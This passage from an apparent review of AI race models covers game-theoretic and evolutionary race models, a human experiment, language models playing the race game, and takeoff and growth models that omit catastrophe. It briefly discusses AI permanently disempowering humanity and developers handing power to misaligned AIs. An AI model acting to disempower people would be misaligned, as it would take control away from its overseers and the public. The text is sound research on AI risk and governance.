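In the stag hunt above, both states pausing is still an equilibrium despite this fear, because a state that races alone doesn't lose. But the fear makes pausing much riskier. With losing worth −1, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to pause too. If losing is as bad as the disaster, that threshold rises to 90 percent.

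Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the fear behind the race but argue that racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the data centres before it is finished. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, and people are most likely to lose control of AI during such a leap. Even a successful project would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. This argument is aimed at people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains can reject both the case for an all-out race and much of the argument against it.

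Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rational state might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control equally bad, so building is the smaller risk. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would reverse the choice.

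They consider such an agreement realistic because they see the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect. But the 11 percent threshold depends on how much better joint restraint is than the other outcomes. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident.

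Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of racing together to 1 because haste increases several dangers besides loss of control, including misuse and nuclear war. Governments need time to respond to these dangers, and tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use to a state that would lose too much by stopping. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3 because a state may not be able to gain a decisive advantage. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

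These changes don't make restraint the better choice. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, and the tie is part of that ranking. They could have broken the tie by counting the danger of catastrophe against the lone racer too, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. Instead, they rely on changing the rival's behaviour through agreements with inspections and penalties, and perhaps through deterrence. One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but it could also escalate to war, and it would stop working once developers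 no longer needed large data centres.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, and warn that a state that starts racing may convince its rival to do the same. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing. Supporters of racing can answer that a secret Chinese programme might leave little public evidence, and that the United States might be too far behind to respond by the time the programme became visible.

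## Do people and AI systems play the race as the theory says?

The models so far assume that developers work out their best replies to one another, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, drop this assumption and use an evolutionary model, in which a hundred simulated players race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

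### How unsafe play spreads

Finishing the race takes W rounds of safe play. In each round, a player chooses safe play, which costs c and moves the player forward one step, or unsafe play, which costs nothing and moves the player forward s steps (s > 1). The two players share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A player that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe in half the rounds, the probability is p/2.

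The setback affects only the unsafe player, and its rival keeps its earnings. The probability p is therefore the probability of a private loss, like a failed product launch, rather than of the shared disaster in the 2013 race.

A player that earns f copies one that earns g with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))),

where β measures how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. In a large population with two strategies, the one more likely to take over is the one that earns more when both are equally common.

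Suppose the prize is so large and so close that players can ignore costs and income along the way. Han and colleagues call this an early race. An unsafe player finishes in W/s rounds, so it earns the prize s times as fast. In units of B/(2W), average earnings per round are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Players earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. Safe play spreads if the top row adds up to more than the bottom row, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds for p are 33 and 78 percent.

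Above 78 percent, safe play spreads on its own. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more by playing safe, so a safety rule helps. Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and earns everyone more, so the same rule would lower earnings. With five players in each race, the upper boundary rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe player can take the prize from all the safe ones.

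The lower boundary depends on measuring earnings per round. Two unsafe players share the same prize as two safe ones but get it in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round. This measure makes sense for a company that will go on to another race, but less so for a single race to build AGI. If the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, it is better for everyone to play safe at any risk above zero, and unsafe play spreads at any risk below 67 percent. The case for leaving low-risk races unregulated therefore depends on the prize being worth more if it arrives sooner.

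In a late race, the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, and safe play can spread even when everyone would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues assume that a player caught being unsafe earns nothing from the market in that round. Take b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a 50 percent chance of being caught. A safe player then earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, because it has the market to itself whenever the rival is caught. An unsafe player earns 1.2(1 − p) against a safe rival and 1.5(1 − p) against an unsafe one. With these numbers, safe play spreads whatever the value of p, although everyone would earn more if all were unsafe when p is below 33 percent.

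Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a late race. But they measure social welfare by the players' average earnings, which leaves out harm to the public.

Their supplement also considers a setback that wipes out the safe rival's earnings. This barely changes an early race, because a safe player that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. In a late race, it makes unsafe play more common, since safe play no longer protects a player from its rival's setback. This setback is still much milder than a shared catastrophe, because a player can lose only what it has earned in the race.

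### Safety rules when nobody knows the risk

A regulator that can't measure p doesn't know whether a safety rule would help. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe players give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. If a safe player can stop an unsafe rival completely, even by stopping itself too, safe play spreads throughout the range where it is needed. But when punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited everyone. Rewarding safe players avoids this problem in several of the cases they study.

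*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes penalties only for players that promise to be safe and then break the promise. A player willing to be safe makes the promise but plays unsafe if its rival refuses to join, so refusing no longer gives the rival an easy win over a safe opponent. When the risk is low, players can decline to promise anything and carry on as before, so the regulator doesn't need to know how high the risk is. This works because the risk falls only on the player that takes it. If the danger were shared, players that refused would endanger everyone else.

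The effects of cooperation are less clear outside these models. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the question of when sharing profits reduces competitive pressure as open.

### When some players have more rivals than others

In the basic model, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players on networks, where each competes with and copies only the players it is linked to. The results barely change on a grid where every player has four neighbours. Unsafe play becomes less common in an early race when a few players have many links and most have few, although some need for regulation remains.

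The benefit comes from the well-connected players, who earn from many races at once, so their neighbours tend to copy them. A safe player gains from being copied, but an unsafe one earns less as its neighbours become unsafe too. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's earnings by its number of links, the benefit nearly disappears.

They also force some of the best-connected players to be safe at all times. In an early race, this sharply reduces unsafe play among the rest. In a late race, forcing only the best-connected player, 0.1 percent of the population, to be safe usually leads everyone to play safe, even when taking risks would have given a higher payoff. Regulating a few central companies could therefore be very effective, but the result comes from populations of about a thousand players. The race to build the most powerful AI has far fewer competitors, and they have less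 time to imitate each other.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the evolutionary race into a game for people. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 completed the experiment and 338 are included in the main analysis. Each participant played a company in one race against one other person.

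Safe play moved a participant forward 1 step and unsafe play 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe play, each earned 1 unit per round, and if both chose unsafe play, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe play, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

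A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was its share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A loser never suffered a setback. Players who stuck to one choice throughout could expect these earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
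|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10 percent treatment, unsafe play is best whatever the rival does. The 60 and 90 percent treatments are stag hunts for players who can't change course. At 60 percent, a player should play safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to play safe. At 90 percent, that threshold falls to 3 percent.

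Participants barely responded to this difference. They chose unsafe play 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent of the time when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect their play. The data did not support either prediction.

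The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results. That group played unsafe more often, but this is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the treatments ran months apart with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

When players respond strongly to earnings, an evolutionary model of this game predicts that unsafe play changes far more sharply with risk than it did among the participants: 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 at the middle one and 2 at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human results by adding a lot of noise. With their best-fitting β of 0.01, a player has only a 62 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 units more. Participants also played only one race, so they could not learn from earlier ones as the simulated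 players do. The experiment therefore tests how people first approach such a race, not where imitation would eventually lead, which it measures poorly.

Looking for other patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. Participants who had just played safe had about 80 percent higher odds of switching to unsafe play if their rival had just played unsafe. In the regression planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. If people do copy their rivals, this gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's argument that visible restraint can last, because such restraint depends on each side racing if the other does.

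The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Participants who had just played safe were more likely to play unsafe if they were behind, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among those who had just played unsafe, the association, if anything, ran the other way. The rules also reward a trailing player for playing unsafe, even one with no fear of falling behind. A player who is sure to lose faces no setback and earns more in every round by playing unsafe. In a race where all players share the catastrophe, the same choice could destroy the player who made it.

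The experiment can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had exactly one rival. Companies and states also differ from anonymous strangers playing for £2, because they can negotiate, hire experts and change course over years, and they answer to courts or voters. The experiment does show that people may not react to a large change in risk even when they know the exact odds. Models in which players switch suddenly at a threshold, such as Stafford and colleagues' race between two states, may therefore exaggerate how sharply real behaviour would change.

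### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17 percent for GPT-5-nano.

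For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report unsafe play at each level of risk, based on 20 records per figure:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
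| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most. It was unsafe in almost every round at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it was rarely unsafe at 60 percent risk either. This pattern is close to what two players would choose to maximise their joint earnings. Cooperation is easier against a copy that makes the same choices, so the result doesn't show how Claude would play against a different rival.

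People also played in more varied ways than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns. People's records included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fit one of only two. This difference is not very surprising, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people.

A model can also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same rules. They don't report the same test for the other seven models, so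 it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

In races among three, four and five copies of the same language model, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither showed the steady decline in safety that the evolutionary model would suggest as rivals join. But there were only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk level, and adding players also changed the earnings per round.

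Instructions affected unsafe play much more than the number of rivals did. Pham and colleagues gave the models one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents make its development decisions, the instructions it gave them could therefore matter more than which model it chose.

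## Why does catastrophe never happen in many AI growth models?

Race models contain very little about how AI gets better, and most use one number to represent everything a developer can build. Forecasters and economists have made far more detailed models of how chips, research and spending produce more capable AI, and of how that AI affects the economy. Three of the main ones are Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the research institute Epoch AI's GATE, and the AI Futures Model, updated in August 2026. None of them has an equation that can end a run in disaster, so the worst possible outcome is that AI improves slowly or stalls.

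### From partial to full automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation in the largest training run after adjusting for better algorithms:

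effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even with the same chips. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed possible.

Without help from AI, covering that distance takes about 12 years in the model. AI shortens this time by automating some of the work. If it automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck, and with Davidson's settings the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. Davidson applies the same reasoning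 to research on chips and algorithms. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and speed up research further. This loop cuts the 12 years to about five. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varied settings, the median was about three years.

Nobody in this model decides how much to invest. Spending grows at assumed rates, which jump when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. Resources for chip research, for example, grow by about 4 percent a year before that point and 17 percent after. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" and lists the model's lack of incentives as a limitation.

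The model's median year for full automation was 2043, but compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson assumed. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025).

Davidson believed that AI at the model's endpoint could very likely "permanently disempower all of humanity if it wanted to". The three-year figure is therefore the time it takes to reach the most dangerous point, and the model doesn't cover what happens there. Elsewhere, the report gives disempowerment as a reason AI might transform the economy sooner, because people could no longer delay its use. A takeover need not interrupt economic growth, so it might not show up in a model that tracks only output.

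### A planner with nothing to fear

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) models the whole world economy. Davidson assumes how fast spending will grow, but in GATE a planner chooses, an imagined single decision-maker who acts for everyone and has no rival. At each moment, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories.

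The share of tasks that AI can automate depends on effective compute. Suppose automation begins to spread at some level of effective compute and is complete at 10,000 times that level. Each tenfold increase then automates another quarter of the tasks that people were still doing at the start. AI systems take over these tasks as "digital workers", output rises, and the planner has more to invest in AI. In Erdil and colleagues' model, unlike Davidson's, AI doesn't do the research itself, so automation leads to more automation only through the extra output.

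The planner tries to maximise the sum over all future time of

exp(−(β − g)t) × u(c),

where c is consumption per person, u(c) is the satisfaction it brings, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth. The formula contains no chance that people will be dead at time t. A modeller could add one by multiplying by exp(−cumulative hazard up to time t).

That change alone would not make the planner careful. If the hazard is a constant h, the new term is exp(−ht), which has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. The planner becomes less patient and invests less in everything, but has no particular reason to avoid dangerous AI, because nothing it does changes h. The planner will give up growth for safety only if its choices affect the hazard.

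The modeller would also have to decide how bad extinction is. GATE uses the standard formula

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η),

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The −1 in the numerator has no effect on the planner's decisions in GATE, because it shifts the value of every plan by the same amount. If the planner could affect survival, however, the −1 would help determine how much it is worth to be alive. Leaving it there and scoring death as zero would make death exactly as good as living on one unit of consumption, whatever that unit happened to be. Economists who let a planner trade growth against survival can't avoid this choice.

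GATE can include uncertainty, but only about how far automation will go. The planner considers some scenarios that turn out to be false, and in each of them AI stalls before it can do every task. The planner may therefore invest less for fear of wasting money, but never for fear of the harm AI might do. Erdil and colleagues include the waste heat from computers as a limit on growth, but not the risk of catastrophe.

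Omitting catastrophe affects how GATE values policy. Users can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation. In the basic version, the cap can never make the planner better off, because the planner could already choose to stay below it. GATE therefore counts every effective slowdown as a loss. This result follows from the assumption that AI is harmless, so it is not evidence against slowing down.

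GATE's default scenario at release had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, a figure met with disbelief in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes the team's surprise at how quickly and reliably explosive growth appeared. According to the documentation, GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns, and they are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

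### One company racing through milestones

The AI Futures Model covers one leading AI company. Kokotajlo and colleagues set in advance how its computing power and staff will grow, and the model calculates when the company's AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", which can replace all the company's coders. Later milestones include AI that can replace all its researchers and, finally, superintelligence.

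AI speeds up the company's research in two ways. Automated coding lets the company run experiments faster, although it soon runs short of computing power for them. AI also gains "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results, so the company makes more progress with the same chips. Better taste helps the company build better AI, which in turn has better taste. This loop can accelerate by itself only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

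In the median case with Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings then take 13 years if each takes 20 percent longer than the last, but only 19 months if each takes 30 percent less time. In the full model, growth in computing power shortens the slower case.

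The model's makers update their forecasts several times a year. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added new ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

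A simple version uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: uplift is 2 today, the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Lifland and colleagues also began to simulate the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from new algorithms. This makes takeoff somewhat slower. It also lets them impose limits on computing power and see how much those limits delay each milestone.

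### What the equations contain

The table compares the three models with what a race model would need. A safety stock is accumulated safety research or protection that lowers the hazard.

| | Davidson's model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Compute needed for full automation; distance from 20 to 100 percent automation; growth in spending | Compute needed for full automation; returns to research; how easily one task can replace another | One company's computing power and staff; trends in coding ability; rate of improvement in research taste |
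| How AI feeds back | Automates research on chips and algorithms, and raises GDP | Raises output, which pays for more AI | Speeds up coding and improves the choice of experiments |
| Who decides on investment | Nobody; growth rates are assumed | One planner for the world | Nobody; growth is assumed |
| What comes out | Years from 20 to 100 percent automation | GDP, consumption, investment and automation | Dates of capability milestones |
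| Hazard rate | No | No | No |
| Chance of survival | No | No | No |
| Safety stock | No | No | No |
| Rival decision-makers | No | No | No |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It too forecasts automation and research output rather than danger.

### Why the modellers leave it out

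Davidson was asking about speed. The framework can forecast when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of 10 billion people, but Davidson says it can't predict "AI kills us all if it's not aligned", although the two may be correlated. Davidson's personal estimates, which adjust the model's results for its known flaws, also leave out any unusually large slowdown caused by fear of catastrophe.

Erdil and colleagues say they left out rivals because including them would have required arbitrary choices about how AI companies compete and made the model harder to solve. They accept that this is a serious limitation, because rival companies may release their systems sooner or later than a planner would. They list six other limitations, including that training data plays no role and that the model treats workers who lose their jobs crudely. Catastrophe isn't on the list, and they give no reason for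 omitting it.

The AI Futures Model's developers think catastrophe is possible. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest worry was that people will hand power to misaligned AIs and realise their mistake too late. The model has a narrower purpose. Since August 2026, its forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues admit that they had been unclear about this, because their documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns when some of them already assumed there would be none. They now think a forecast of the fastest feasible progress is more informative than one that includes a guess about how much slowdown will occur.

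The assumption makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but it excludes the behaviour that race models are meant to explain. A developer that slows down out of fear, or because its rival has agreed to slow down too, is not following the fastest feasible path.

A lack of data is probably another reason for the omission. Davidson could estimate the returns to chip research from past spending and performance, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a hazard rate. A modeller would have to set the rate by judgement, and might reasonably prefer to keep it separate from the better-supported parts of the model.

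### Adding a hazard to a finished trajectory

The simplest way to add danger to one of these models is to run it first and then apply a hazard rate to the result. Suppose the model predicts an 18-month takeoff, and the modeller adds a hazard of 1 percent a month. The cumulative hazard is 0.18, and the probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−0.18), or about 16 percent.

Adding the hazard doesn't change which systems the company trains or when it trains them, because nobody in the model notices the danger or responds to it. If the modeller raises the hazard to 10 percent a month, the probability of disaster rises to 83 percent, but the company still reaches every milestone on schedule unless disaster strikes first.

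The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, also places risk figures beside the model. Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from its worked example, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. Strict safety regulation lowers that chance to about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project calculates that, with three leading companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each. It offers all these numbers as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

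A limit on monthly risk doesn't account for how long the danger lasts. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk per month reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If regulation also stretched the takeoff to 36 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 66 percent.

The effect of a slowdown on risk depends on an assumption that can't be derived from the trajectory. The table shows what happens to the 17 percent risk from the single company if a slowdown doubles the length of the takeoff from 18 to 36 months.

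| How the danger builds up | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| With time, at 1 percent a month | 17% | 30% |
| With progress, by the same amount at each step | 17% | 17% |
| Halving the speed cuts the monthly hazard to a quarter | 17% | 9% |

The first row is a state risk and the second is a transition risk. In the third row, the company uses the extra time to make each step safer. Slowing down is harmful if the first row is right, useless if the second is right, and helpful if the third is right. All three are compatible with the same forecast of AI progress.

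The model can still help with part of the problem. The AI Futures Project used it to estimate how much a rule on computing power would delay each milestone. The rule would make companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research. This leaves 5 percent for improving their AI, though the authors assume that the safety research helps with that too. They conclude that most of the extra time would come too early, while AI was still relatively weak. They would rather have it late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. The delays are calculated from the model's equations, but the preference for later delays is the authors' own judgment.

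### Letting the danger change the trajectory

For the danger to influence developers' behaviour, a model has to give them a reason to care about it and the ability to act. A small made-up example, with the same structure as the race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, shows how much difference this makes.

Two companies go through the 18-month takeoff side by side. The hazard rises steadily from zero to 2 percent a month, so the cumulative hazard is again 0.18, and the probability of disaster is 17 percent if both companies finish. Each company's own progress raises its profit by 2 percent a month, and its rival's progress lowers it by 1 percent. As in Fudenberg and Koh's race, either company can stop permanently at any time.

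If each company decides for itself when to stop, it stops in month 18, when the hazard reaches 2 percent, so the takeoff is completed. If a common rule makes the companies stop together at the point that is best for both, they stop in month 9, when the hazard reaches 1 percent. The probability of disaster is then 4 percent, and the companies never build the AI expected in month 18.

Now suppose the technology is twice as dangerous, so that the hazard climbs twice as fast.

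| What the companies do | Original danger | Twice the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the danger and finish | 17% | 30% |
| Each decide for themselves when to stop | 17% | 9% |
| Stop together | 4% | 2% |

In the first row, which adds the hazard to a finished trajectory, a more dangerous technology raises the probability of disaster. When the companies react, a more dangerous technology lowers that probability, because each company stops in month 9 instead of month 18. A forecaster who treated the 18-month trajectory as fixed would get both the length of the takeoff and the direction of the effect wrong.

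The first two rows both give 17 percent at the original danger, so we can't tell from a single observed trajectory whether developers are reacting to risk. We need to know what they would do if the danger changed. Gan's takeoff model, in which rival companies share a hazard, is an attempt to work this out.

Feedback also depends on what developers believe. If the danger doubles without the companies noticing, they carry on to month 18 and the disaster probability is 30 percent, the same as if they had ignored it. Even people who know the odds may not react, as Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment showed. A model in which nobody reacts overstates the risk from developers who can see the danger and stop in time, but it may describe inattentive or overconfident developers better than a model in which everyone responds perfectly.

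## How much risk would a single planner accept for growth?

AI is harmless in GATE. Other economists have built growth models in which AI may also kill everyone, and have asked how much of that risk a planner should accept. Like GATE, these models contain no race. The simplest is in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024).

### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner that can run an advanced AI for T years. If consumption per person starts at c₀, it rises to c = c₀ × exp(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c for ever afterwards. Death counts as zero, so the planner maximises

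exp(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the satisfaction from a year of life at consumption c. Running the AI slightly longer raises satisfaction at the rate g × c × u′(c), but it also puts the whole of u(c) at risk at the rate δ. The planner stops when the two are equal, which gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

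Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent a year, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The right side is then 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how much they still gain from extra consumption.

Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the value of a year of life is 6 + log(c/c₀). It reaches 10 when log(c/c₀) = 4, so consumption has risen by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving them is exp(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

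Log utility is the γ = 1 case of a more general formula in which γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before. If c₀ is 1, satisfaction is then 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value starts at 6 and reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so consumption has to rise by only 57 percent. The planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner switches it off after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent chance.

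The answer also depends heavily on the hazard. In the table, the rows for 2 and 1 percent come from Jones, and the other two use the same formulas.

| Hazard per year | Years of use, γ = 1 | Chance of extinction, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Chance of extinction, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 3% |

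At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so the planner never turns the AI on. With log utility, the planner accepts a higher total risk when the AI is safer, because it runs the AI for so much longer. Stafford and colleagues found similar risk compensation between rival states, but here there is no rival and the planner is better off. A rise in total risk after a safety improvement therefore doesn't by itself show that competition has caused harm.

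People who consume less would accept more risk. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, someone who consumes half the US average would want to run the AI for 11 years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. Someone who consumes the average would want to run it for 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent chance.

### What could justify a large risk?

Jones also considers a single decision about whether to adopt AI, where all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still adopt AI. "Infinite consumption" stands for a technological singularity that makes everyone unimaginably rich at once.

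| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ = 2, the planner would accept at most a 7 percent risk of disaster, even in exchange for infinite consumption. Satisfaction is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so if consumption would otherwise stay flat, the planner would accept a risk of up to one-seventh, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth would deliver part of the same gain without AI, which halves the limit to 7 percent.

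Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In the last two columns, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

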